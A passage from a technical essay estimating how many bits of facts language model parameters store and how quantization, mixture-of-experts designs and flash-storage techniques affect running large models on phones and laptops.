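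A better measure would be how much an observer could infer about an animal's experience from its synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* derived such a measure for a type of Hopfield network, where the experience is a known set of patterns. It found that an observer can learn more from synapses in combination than the sum of what could be learned from each alone. Studies of single synapses would miss this extra information. But the combined information can't exceed the total capacity of the synapses, so it can't raise the figures in the upper rows of the table.

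The remaining explanation, which matters most for devices, is Landauer's speculation that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than those facts require. This is close to Cannell's view that a network needs to be much larger than its compressed contents. If Landauer was right, a device with room for 125 MB of memories might store everything a person remembers and still be unable to use it as a person does. Engineers can look for a similar effect in an artificial network by removing or rounding off its parameters and seeing which abilities it loses.

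## How many parameters facts and reasoning take

Researchers can question an artificial network about everything in its training data and divide how much it knows by its number of parameters, whereas nobody can read what a synapse has learned. For facts, this gives a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, or nearly 4 by the most generous measure. Nobody has a comparable number for reasoning, and the evidence there is indirect. Models of a given size keep getting better at reasoning tests but hardly improve at recalling obscure facts. The minimum size of a capable model therefore depends a good deal on how many facts it has to store.

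### Two bits per parameter

Measuring how much a real model knows is hard because nobody knows how much information its training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. A program generated as many as 20 million fictional people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer, chosen at random from fixed lists. Templates turned these details into short biographies. The researchers then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies.

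Because the details are chosen at random, the information in them is easy to count. A birth city chosen from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 takes about 16 bits. One person's details come to about 48 bits, and the details and names of 20 million people come to about a billion bits. No detail can be predicted from another, so a model has to store them all.

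Models often learn a fact only partly. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200 has learned nothing about it, while one that gives it a probability of one half has learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula uses a model's errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must be storing.

When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. This limit changed little with the number and width of the layers or the length and variety of the facts. The designs of Llama and Mistral, two families of open models, gave the same result as the older GPT-2 design. So did models without feed-forward layers, where many researchers believed facts were stored.

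In a side experiment they mention only briefly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that deleting the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the facts. This is a problem for Karpathy's idea of stripping memorized material out of a model, because the facts aren't stored in one part that a developer could remove. Keeping them out during training would probably be easier.

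The figure of 2 bits per parameter covers facts that a model can use to answer questions, a harder task than reciting text. In earlier work by the same researchers, models that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. Varying the wording fixed this, and models trained on 40 versions of each biography still stored nearly as many facts per parameter as the others.

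Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they guess is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Those sources have about 20.5 billion words between them, so 14 billion bits is only about 0.7 bits per word. Storing the exact text would take about 120 billion bits at 1 bit per character, the rate behind Zheng and Meister's typing estimate. The guess is right only if nearly 90 percent of those bits are wording, repetition and things a model could infer.

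### Rare facts and junk

A model reaches 2 bits per parameter only when each fact is repeated many times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and GPT-2's design stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs. The capital of the United States may appear a million times in a large web dataset, but a fact that only specialists need may appear just a few times.

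Irrelevant text in the training data reduces how much useful information a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful information as they had without the irrelevant text. Even when each fact appeared 1,000 times, they stored slightly less than they had with 100 appearances and no irrelevant text.

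This only partly supports Karpathy's claim that junk takes up most of a large model's parameters. The models in the experiment learned almost nothing from the junk, so it can't have filled their parameters, but it greatly slowed their learning of everything else. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, the reduction in how much the models learned from the biographies shrank from twentyfold to twofold.

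Real models train on a lot of junk, and many facts appear rarely in their training data, so they probably store well under 2 bits of useful facts per parameter. Cleaner data could bring a small model closer to that limit without adding parameters.

### Whether the limit is really 2 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by using data with no meaning. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits of information and a sequence carries 704. They measured how much a model had memorized by calculating how many bits it would take to write down the data with the model's help and subtracting that from the data's total. As they added more sequences, the memorized amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per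 parameter.

The figures probably differ partly because continuing a random string is easier than answering a question. A model trained on biographies also has to store how English sentences work and how to get from a name to a birth date. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to useful knowledge, and 3.6 bits is closer to a model's raw capacity.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, where memorizing competes with learning general patterns. The models memorized sets of text that were small enough to fit within their capacity. Once the text exceeded that capacity, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting passages they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model has to save space by using the same parameters for many examples. Karpathy makes a similar argument about people's poor memories. But a large model with enough data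 also generalizes, so this doesn't show that small models reason better.

A third study seems at first to break both limits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, that could learn a set of facts perfectly. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as "Paris" and "capital of" lead to "France", but the program picked the objects at random. The necessary width of the network grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

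d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Here N is the number of facts and d is the network's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough, and the layer that did the processing had only 4,617 parameters. To hold all the facts in that layer, each parameter would have to store about 150 bits, which is impossible for a 16-bit or 32-bit number.

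This is because the count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of d numbers for every word in the vocabulary. Each subject in the experiment was a separate word, so the table had about 316,000 parameters, or 99 percent of the total. When Basareh and colleagues included the table, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest sets of facts.

Shrinking the table didn't increase the amount stored per parameter. The team kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the vocabulary. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the table was much smaller, but the network needed a width of 45. Averaged over all parameters, storage was about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one.

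Basareh and colleagues searched hard for the best training settings and showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, so their agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li is good evidence that longer training wouldn't raise the limit much. But their largest set had fewer than 50,000 facts, none from natural text. They also cite a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. This doesn't help a phone, because its memory holds a fixed number of bits, and N random facts contain at least N bits, so each of those parameters needs more digits as N grows.

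A network can be smaller if some of the facts it learns follow from others. In one of the team's data sets, a third of the facts followed from the rest, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Well-tuned networks learned this set with a smaller width than they needed for an equally large set of random facts. A model that can derive a fact doesn't have to store it, which is one reason why reasoning may need less memory than knowledge.

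The limit would also lower Byrnes's 10 GB estimate of what an adult has learned, which allowed 100 GB for the contents of GPT-3. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters hold at most 44 GB of facts. If his other guesses are right, an adult has learned about 4.4 GB.

### How fast models have improved at a given size

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

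ρ = N̂ / N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same test score. A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. The team found N̂ as follows:

- They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how the error on test answers falls as size and training data increase.
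- Most of these models were too small to do better than guessing on the tests. The team therefore used larger, well-trained open models to find how the error relates to the test score.
- For any other model, they worked backward from its score to an error, and from the error to the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

They measured the density of 29 open models, using five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density of any model doubled roughly every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, did about as well as Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023.

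If this continued, a phone would eventually be able to run a model as capable as any that exists now. But Xiao and colleagues' estimates for larger models rely on a formula they fitted to models with under a billion parameters. The five tests were also public, so developers could train on similar questions and raise a model's scores by more than its ability improved. Xiao and colleagues also found that when developers shrank a large model, by removing parameters or by training a small model to imitate it, the smaller version usually had lower density than the original.

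The trend can't continue forever for any given level of ability. Doubling every 3.3 months for three years multiplies density by about 1,900, so a model with under 4 million parameters should now match Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold less than 1 MB, which is less than the 1.6 MB that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated an adult needs for the English language alone.

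### A test of obscure facts

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests the Densing Law. If density had grown for facts too, a new model should know more than an older one of the same size.

Li collected 1,400 questions, such as the year a particular museum opened or the field in which a little-known computer scientist works. Li tested six models of different sizes on them and sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty by the smallest model that answered correctly, with the last level for questions that none of the six got right. After removing 89 questions that were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer, Li compared the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone explained 91 percent of the variation in scores.

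The table uses Li's fitted line to estimate how a typical model of each size would score. It assumes 4 bits per parameter and no loss from quantization.

| Parameters | Memory for the model | Estimated score on Li's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 34% |
| 12 billion | 6 GB | 41% |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 48% |
| 200 billion | 100 GB | 61% |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 72% |

A flagship phone could run a model from the second row if about half its memory were free, and a laptop with 128 GB could run one from the fourth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, about twice the 41 percent estimated for the phone. Individual models can score about 8 points above or below the line. The questions cover many facts that almost nobody needs, so a model that scores 41 percent doesn't necessarily lack most of what a scientist uses.

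To look for a trend, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted this formula:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

β₁ measures the effect of size, and β₂ measures how much a model of fixed size gains with each month of progress. Li put the doubling time of the Densing Law at 3.5 months. With β₁ at 0.149, β₂ should then be 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or about 0.0129, which would add 15 percentage points a year. The actual figure was 0.0013, or less than 2 points a year, and its 95 percent range ran from −0.0004 to 0.0033. It is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the prediction.

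Slow progress is still possible. At the top of that range, the number of facts per parameter would double about every 14 months. At the central estimate, doubling would take nearly three years.

Li also found that total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' scores, while active parameters explained only 41 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment supports this. Their model had 32 experts in each layer and used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter. A device therefore has to store a whole mixture-of-experts model to have all its facts.

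### How far to trust the test

Li's paper is a preprint by a single author, and the first version had serious faults. An independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), reran the code and found that it didn't match the paper's text. The program subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 9.4 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without any review.

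These faults greatly affected the paper's most publicized claim, that the questions can reveal the size of models whose makers keep it secret. The first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. After correcting both problems, the reviewers got about 1.5 trillion, but they didn't trust that number either. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range from about a third of that to three times as much.

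The flat trend in factual recall is much more robust. The reviewers recalculated it with separate terms for each developer and each family of models, without the models that had helped to sort the questions, and with both ways of scoring. Each time, the trend stayed close to zero and far from the Densing Law's prediction. They added that this doesn't refute Xiao and colleagues, whose law was not about recalling obscure facts.

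A model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent. The newer model scored more than 20 points lower overall, although it probably hadn't stored fewer facts. If newer open models also refuse more often, Li's test could miss some real progress. Developers may also have little reason to teach small models obscure facts, so the flat trend doesn't prove that these models can't store more of them.

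### How small a model can reason

Li fitted the same kind of formula to published scores on four standard tests. The table shows how much open models gained each month at a fixed size.

| Test | What it covers | Models compared | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 30 | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder questions from many subjects | 25 | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | exam questions from many subjects | 30 | 0.6 points |
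| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

The first and last rows differ greatly. Over a year, a model of fixed size gained about 24 points on science questions that take several steps of reasoning and almost nothing on plain facts. The developers published these scores themselves, and only ten models had a SimpleQA score, but the results on Li's own questions show a similar pattern.

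Li's explanation is that skills, unlike facts, can be compressed. Better training probably accounts for much of the gain, and some may come from training on questions that resemble the tests. Newer models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which may add to the gain by using more computation instead of more parameters. Such reasoning helps much less with facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without it and found that it raised factual scores by only 2.3 points on average, with no benefit on the most obscure questions. On a phone, writing out the reasoning saves memory but makes the user wait.

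If the Densing Law held for reasoning, we could use it to estimate how far a small model lags behind a large one. A model with a trillion parameters is 83 times the size of one with 12 billion. Closing that gap would take 6.4 doublings of capability per parameter, or about 21 months. A 200-billion-parameter model on a large laptop would need about 8 months. Reasoning on a phone would therefore always be a little under two years behind, and the gap in factual knowledge would remain.

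The results from the small search agents described earlier fit a lag of this kind but don't confirm it. LiteResearcher-4B beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on everyday research tasks but fell far behind it on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-V3.2 is 168 times larger, so at the Densing Law's rate, models the size of LiteResearcher-4B would take about two years to match it. If 4-billion-parameter models still fall well short of DeepSeek-V3.2 on that exam two years after its release, even with search, that would be a good reason to think hard reasoning doesn't compress as easily as Li and Karpathy believe.

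None of this gives a minimum size, because the standard tests are much shorter than a research project. Scientific questions also usually need both facts and reasoning, so a gain on GPQA can't show how many parameters each one takes.

### Rounding parameters to fewer bits

Quantization replaces every parameter with the nearest of a few permitted values. There are 256 permitted values at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits, four at 2 bits and two at 1 bit. The software usually stores a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, which makes the file slightly larger.

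Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models at 16 bits and then rounded the parameters with GPTQ, a widely used method. Rounding to 8 bits did no noticeable harm, even to models full of facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut their capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

The number of facts that fit in a fixed amount of memory is the number of parameters multiplied by the facts in each. If M is the memory in bits, b the bits per parameter, and c(b) the facts a parameter holds at that precision, the total is

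F = (M / b) × c(b)

The precision that fits the most facts into a given amount of memory is the one with the highest c(b)/b, the bits of facts stored per bit of memory. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, this ratio is 0.125 at 16 bits (2/16), 0.25 at 8 bits and 0.175 at 4 bits. A phone would therefore store more facts with an 8-bit model than with a 4-bit model that had twice as many parameters. The 4-bit model would store more only if each of its parameters held more than 1 bit of facts.

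It may well do so in practice. These models were as full as the researchers could make them, and rounding does less harm to a model with spare capacity. GPTQ also rounds the parameters only after training. With rounding during training, a model can learn values that still work at low precision. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need this, but they didn't test it.

Very high precision wastes memory. When Morris and colleagues trained models at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit, the memory needed for the parameters doubled, but average capacity rose only 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

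No method can store more than 1 bit of facts in a 1-bit parameter. A model that holds 2 bits of facts per parameter must therefore lose at least half of its facts when rounded to 1 bit. Morris and colleagues mention that other researchers have reduced models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter and kept much of their usefulness. Those models may have had spare capacity, or the tests may not have covered the lost facts. When a company advertises a 1-bit model for its reasoning scores, buyers should also ask for its score on obscure facts.

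A 1-bit model could still be a good use of memory, because eight times as many parameters fit in the same space as at 8 bits. Each parameter would have to hold more than 0.25 bits of facts for the model to store more facts than the 8-bit one, or more than 0.5 bits if parameters were 2-bit. Neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Morris and colleagues measured capacity at these precisions or how rounding affects reasoning.

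### What fits in 6 GB

Suppose a phone with 12 GB of main memory can spare 6 GB for a model's parameters. That is 48 billion bits, enough for 12 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If each parameter stores 2 bits of facts, the model would hold 24 billion bits of facts, or 3 GB. The table corrects this figure for the information lost to rounding.

| How the model is stored | Parameters in 6 GB | Facts per parameter | Total facts |
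|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 3 billion | 2 bits | 0.75 GB |
| 8 bits | 6 billion | 2 bits | 1.5 GB |
| 4 bits, if rounding did no harm | 12 billion | 2 bits | 3 GB |
| 4 bits, rounded after training | 12 billion | 0.7 bits | 1.05 GB |

A very well-trained model could therefore realistically hold 1 to 1.5 GB of facts. Even 1 GB is enough for the details of about 170 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, and is about eight times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Facts that appear only about 100 times in the training text would take roughly twice as much space, and a model that learned from poorly filtered web pages might hold far less.

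Byrnes's estimate implies more memory than this. Even after the correction to 4.4 GB, an adult's learned content would take 17.5 billion parameters if each stores 2 bits of it. At 8 bits of memory per parameter, the model would need 17.5 GB, which is too much for the main memory of a 12 GB phone but fits on a 32 GB laptop. The phone could run it only if most of that content were facts it could look up instead, or if it could leave part of the model in flash storage.

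## Whether a model must fit in main memory

By Byrnes's corrected figures, a model that contained everything an adult has learned would take about 17.5 GB, more than the 12 GB of main memory in a flagship phone. The same phone has at least 256 GB of flash storage, so it could store the model, but whether it could run it would depend on how quickly it can read flash. *LEVER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical speed of phone flash as 5 GB/s, about a twenty-third of the iPhone 18 Pro's memory bandwidth. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, so with 6 GB of the model in main memory and 11.5 GB in flash, the phone would need at least 2.3 seconds per token.

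People disagree about whether running models from flash is worthwhile. Willison wrote in a note on 24 March 2026 that the technique "has legs", while a commenter on Hacker News called any model too big for main memory "so slow as to be impractical and almost useless". Whether the technique is practical depends mainly on how much of the model a device has to read for each token.

### Reading only the parameters a token needs

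Apple researchers published the basic method in a 2023 paper, *LLM in a flash*. In the models they used, most of the units in certain layers output zero for any given token, so the program could skip those units' weights. It kept the weights used for the last few tokens in main memory, since the next token tends to use many of the same ones, and fetched only the missing ones from flash. It also stored weights that are used together as one block in flash, because one long read is much faster than many short ones.

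Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* quotes the main result, that a device could run models up to twice the size of its available main memory. On a general processor, this was 4 to 5 times faster than simple loading from flash, and on a graphics processor it was 20 to 25 times faster. Doubling 6 GB gives 12 GB, which is enough for 24 billion parameters at 4 bits but less than 17.5 GB. Most newer models also have few units that output exactly zero, so there is less to skip.

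A mixture of experts gets a similar saving by design. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and usually has most of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, developers replace the feed-forward part with many smaller networks, called experts. Each layer then handles a token as follows:

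- A small network called a router gives every expert in the layer a score for this token.
- The program runs only the few experts with the highest scores.
- It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer, where another router chooses again.

Training doesn't divide the work among experts by subject, such as chemistry or history, as the name suggests. The choice of experts usually changes with every token, so a programmer can't keep the programming experts and delete the rest. A Hacker News commenter wrote that people have tried removing experts and that the resulting models were not good.

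Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stores about 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 60 layers with 512 experts each. For each token, a layer uses 10 of these and one shared expert that always runs. Each expert has three tables of 4,096 by 1,024 weights, or about 12.6 million parameters. Together, the experts have about 386 billion parameters, or 97 percent of the model, but the 600 that the routers choose for a token have only 7.5 billion. The other 9.5 billion active parameters are the same for every token.

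A device can therefore keep the parameters it always uses in main memory and leave the experts in flash. This works particularly well for storing facts, since Li found that factual scores depend more on total parameters than on active ones. A rough rule of thumb sometimes used for overall ability is to multiply the total by the active parameters and take the square root, which would make this model about as capable as an ordinary one with 82 billion parameters.

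### A 397-billion-parameter model on a laptop

In March 2026, a developer named Dan Woods ran this model on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of main memory. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Woods gave the Apple paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had it run 90 experiments to find the fastest program. The first version stored the experts at 2 bits per parameter, used 120 GB of flash and generated more than 5.5 tokens per second. About 5.5 GB of other parameters stayed in main memory. Woods also reduced the number of experts per layer from 10 to 4.

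The 2-bit version often made mistakes when writing instructions for other software. fiveangle's *Flashchat*, a copy of the program with its documentation, gives an example in which the model put backslashes around a word where the format requires quotation marks. Woods switched to 4 bits, which fixed the problem but increased the file to 209 GB and lowered the speed to 4.36 tokens per second.

The documentation also gives timings for each step. At 4 bits, one expert takes up about 6.75 MB, so 4 experts in each of 60 layers come to 1.6 GB per token. The laptop keeps recently used experts in spare main memory, which holds 71 percent of those needed, so only about 0.47 GB has to come from flash. Reading that much should take 27 milliseconds at the drive's top speed of 17.5 GB/s. In practice, getting experts takes 2.41 milliseconds per layer, or 145 milliseconds per token, more than half of the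 program's total time. Some of that time goes to copying experts already in main memory, but short reads at unpredictable moments are also much slower than one long read.

Woods and Claude tried several ways of guessing which experts the next layer would need and fetching them early. Reusing the previous token's choice of experts was right 25 percent of the time and made the program 18 percent slower. A small network trained to predict the choices was right only 31 percent of the time. The laptop's flash drive and graphics processor also compete for access to the same main memory, so when one sped up, the other slowed down.

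### The same model on a phone

A few days later, a developer who goes by anemll showed the model running on an iPhone 17 Pro. Anemll explains in *Flash-iOS* that the app requests more main memory from the operating system than apps normally get. The app can also split each expert into as many as eight pieces and read them from flash in parallel. The phone generated 0.6 tokens per second.

This speed matches a simple estimate that assumes the phone fetches every active parameter from flash for each token. The model's 17 billion active parameters take up 8.5 GB at 4 bits each, and reading 8.5 GB at 5 GB/s takes 1.7 seconds. But the phone can keep 5.5 GB of them in main memory, so it doesn't have to fetch those from flash each time. The table shows what happens when the estimate accounts for this.

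| What the phone reads from flash for each token | Amount | Time at 5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 billion active parameters, 4 bits | 8.5 GB | 1.7 seconds |
| 10 experts per layer, 4 bits | 3.8 GB | 0.75 seconds |
| 4 experts per layer, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 0.30 seconds |
| 4 experts per layer, 2 bits | 0.75 GB | 0.15 seconds |
| 4 experts per layer, 1 bit | 0.4 GB | 0.08 seconds |

We can't tell from the speed which of these settings the phone used, and *Flash-iOS* doesn't give the number of bits or experts. One commenter on Hacker News understood that the experts were at 1 bit, while anemll wrote there about adding support for 3, 5 and 8 bits. Whatever the setting, the phone took at least twice as long as reading from flash at 5 GB/s would take. On the laptop, getting the experts took more than five times as long as it would have at the drive's top speed. A similar slowdown on the phone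 would account for nearly all of its time with four 4-bit experts per layer. Main memory can't be the main cause, because the phone can read 5.5 GB from it in 0.07 seconds. Someone with the same phone could settle the question by timing each step, as Woods did.

If most of the delay comes from inefficient reading, better software could make the phone several times faster. But the phone also has much less spare main memory for recently used experts. The laptop had about 35 GB for them, while a 12 GB phone has a few gigabytes at most after loading the 5.5 GB, so it must fetch a larger share of the experts from flash.

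At 0.6 tokens per second, a model writes about 30 words per minute, a quarter of the speed of Zheng and Meister's fast typist. That would be tolerable if the model wrote only its answer, but writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning first would take 2.3 hours, or 19 minutes on the laptop. Someone who wants a hard problem solved by the next morning could accept either wait, so low speed doesn't make the model less capable in principle. But it does rule out conversation and any research task that requires many attempts.

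### Reading the prompt

Prompts cause more trouble for a model in flash than for one in main memory. Prefill loses much of its usual efficiency in a mixture of experts, because different tokens in the prompt choose different experts. If 100 tokens each chose 4 of a layer's 512 experts at random, they would use about

512 × (1 − (508/512)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 278

of them, or more than half. The phone would then read over 110 GB before writing a word, which takes more than 20 seconds at 5 GB/s. Real tokens overlap more than random ones, so the true figure is lower, but one commenter on Hacker News called the iPhone's wait for the first token "atrocious".

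A smaller model does better. Daily News' *Gemma 4 26B Model Run on iPhone 17 Pro via Model Paging* reports that a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, with its experts stored in flash, read prompts at 34.4 tokens per second and wrote at 3.5. At that rate, reading 100,000 tokens of retrieved text would take 48 minutes. A phone could therefore use a large model in flash to recall facts, or a small agent that relies on long searches to look them up, but having the large model read what the small one finds would be slow.

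The context of a 400B Qwen model would fit in an iPhone 17 Pro's main memory even though the model itself would not, but filling the context would be slow. A commenter in anemll's *iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM*, a discussion on Hacker News, argued that the phone couldn't have enough main memory for the context. According to Qwen's specifications, however, only 15 of the model's 60 layers save results for every token, and each saves 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 31 kilobytes per token, or 0.3 GB for 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B, a model with about a hundredth as many parameters, needs nearly five times as much.

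### What the shortcuts cost in quality

The speeds above matter little if the shortcuts leave a model no better than a small one. Woods's program used 4 experts instead of the 10 the developers intended, and he reported that quality fell most sharply at 3. Claude concluded that 2-bit experts were as good as 4-bit ones, but Willison found that it gave little detail about the tests, and the trouble with quotation marks soon showed that the conclusion was wrong. *Your SSD Is the New GPU* suggests that a good model with 30 billion parameters, held entirely in main memory at 4 bits and running at 25 tokens per second, might be more useful in practice.

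Heavy rounding alone may do less damage than this suggests. In Hacker News' *Flash-MoE*, a user reported running the same 397-billion-parameter model at about 2.5 bits per parameter on a desktop Mac, at about 20 tokens per second. It scored 82.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, the test of hard science questions. This version was small enough for a machine with 128 GB of main memory and didn't use flash. This is one user's result, and multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal faults such as the misplaced backslashes. The reduction from 10 experts to 4 is therefore the more doubtful shortcut, and running a standard set of tests with each number would show how much it worsens the model's answers.

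Independent comparisons on phones don't yet show whether a model must fit in main memory. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* covers 39 models on the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra, but it includes only models that fit in 8 GB of memory with room for a short context.

### Choosing experts once per prompt

Apple's own solution is to change experts much less often. In June 2026, Apple described AFM 3 Core Advanced, a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices. The device keeps the full model in flash and uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. A small network uses the prompt to select a set of experts, which the device loads into main memory. These experts and a large block of shared parameters form an ordinary small model that generates the answer. The selection changes only periodically as the answer gets longer.

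If each change replaces a billion parameters at 2 bits each, the device must read 0.25 GB, which takes 0.05 seconds at 5 GB/s. If it did this for every token, it could write at most 20 tokens per second, even if it did no other work. If it does this every 32 tokens, the delay averages 1.6 milliseconds per token, which nobody would notice.

The figure of about 32 tokens comes from *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026). Simon measured the model from outside on a MacBook Pro, using tools that record which parts of a file the computer reads and how much memory each program occupies. He found that the experts take up a 4.95 GB file in flash and that another 636 MiB (about 0.67 GB) always stays loaded. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety filters occupied 2.0 GiB of main memory, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of similar size loaded in the usual way.

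Simon measured Apple's model at about 2 bits per parameter, so all of it would fit in the main memory of a 12 GB phone, though with little room left for other apps. So far, Apple has used the design mainly to keep memory free for other programs, although on its page it presents the design as a way past the limits of main memory, and it could work with a larger model. Apple also states there that traditional models, including mixtures of experts, need all their weights in main memory. Woods and anemll had shown three months earlier that this isn't strictly true, though their results also show why a phone maker would want something faster.

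The drawback is that an expert chosen for a whole passage can't suit each word in it. For each 32 tokens it generates, the model can use at most 4 billion parameters, and it can't use facts stored in the other 16 billion until the next selection. This should matter little when an answer stays on one subject, but it may matter a good deal when a question combines several. Keeping separate specialist models in flash has the same weakness.

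Apple's evaluations don't test this. For the 20-billion-parameter model, they cover only speech:

- Listeners rated its synthetic voice 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing system. For conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82.
- In dictation, people preferred its output 44.7 percent of the time and the previous system's 17.6 percent.

In both cases, the model used only 1 billion parameters at a time. Apple also reported that people preferred its new text model to last year's, but that comparison was for AFM 3 Core, a separate model with 3 billion parameters. It published no results for the larger model on written questions, factual knowledge or reasoning, and none with 4 billion active parameters. Apple promised to publish a technical report with more benchmarks later in the summer. Simon wrote in late October that there was still no model card, the document in which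 developers usually describe a model and its performance.

In his own small test of 20 math problems, Apple's model came last of four. He also points out that Apple, in its guide for app developers, advises against using its on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning. Apple designed the model for tasks such as dictation, summaries and sorting text, so its poor math score is weak evidence of how a model with the same structure would do if its developers had trained it mainly to reason.

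### Drafting in main memory and checking from flash

Lever, a system by Wang and colleagues, works with ordinary models, in which every parameter is active. They first stored several models in flash on a OnePlus 12, a phone from 2024, and timed how long each took to generate one token.

| Model | Arithmetic | Reading from flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
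| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 1.05 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 seconds | 0.99 seconds | 1.08 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.14 seconds | 1.97 seconds | 2.11 seconds |

Reading took 78 to 93 percent of the time. Lever reduces the number of readings through speculative decoding. A small model in main memory quickly drafts the next few tokens. The phone then reads the large model from flash once and uses it to check the whole draft, as it would process a prompt. It keeps the tokens up to the first one that the large model would not have written, and the small model starts a new draft from there. One reading of the large model can therefore produce several tokens.

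Earlier versions of this method were for data centers, where checking extra tokens takes almost no extra time. On a phone, which has much less computing power, checking 16 draft tokens with Llama-3.1-8B took 0.83 seconds, and checking 32 took 1.26 seconds. A draft that is too short makes the phone read flash too often, while one that is too long wastes time on tokens that the large model will reject. Lever estimates how likely each possible token is to survive and how much time it would add, then includes only those worth checking. Partway through the large model, it also drops the parts of the draft that already look wrong.

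On average, Lever was 2.93 times as fast as simply running the model from flash and 1.50 times as fast as standard speculative decoding. If the 2.93-times speedup held for Qwen3-14B, the phone would write about 1.4 tokens per second instead of 0.5. But a model of this size takes only about 7 GB at 4 bits and nearly fits in main memory anyway. The time spent reading flash grows with model size, so an ordinary model with 200 billion parameters would still need many seconds per token.

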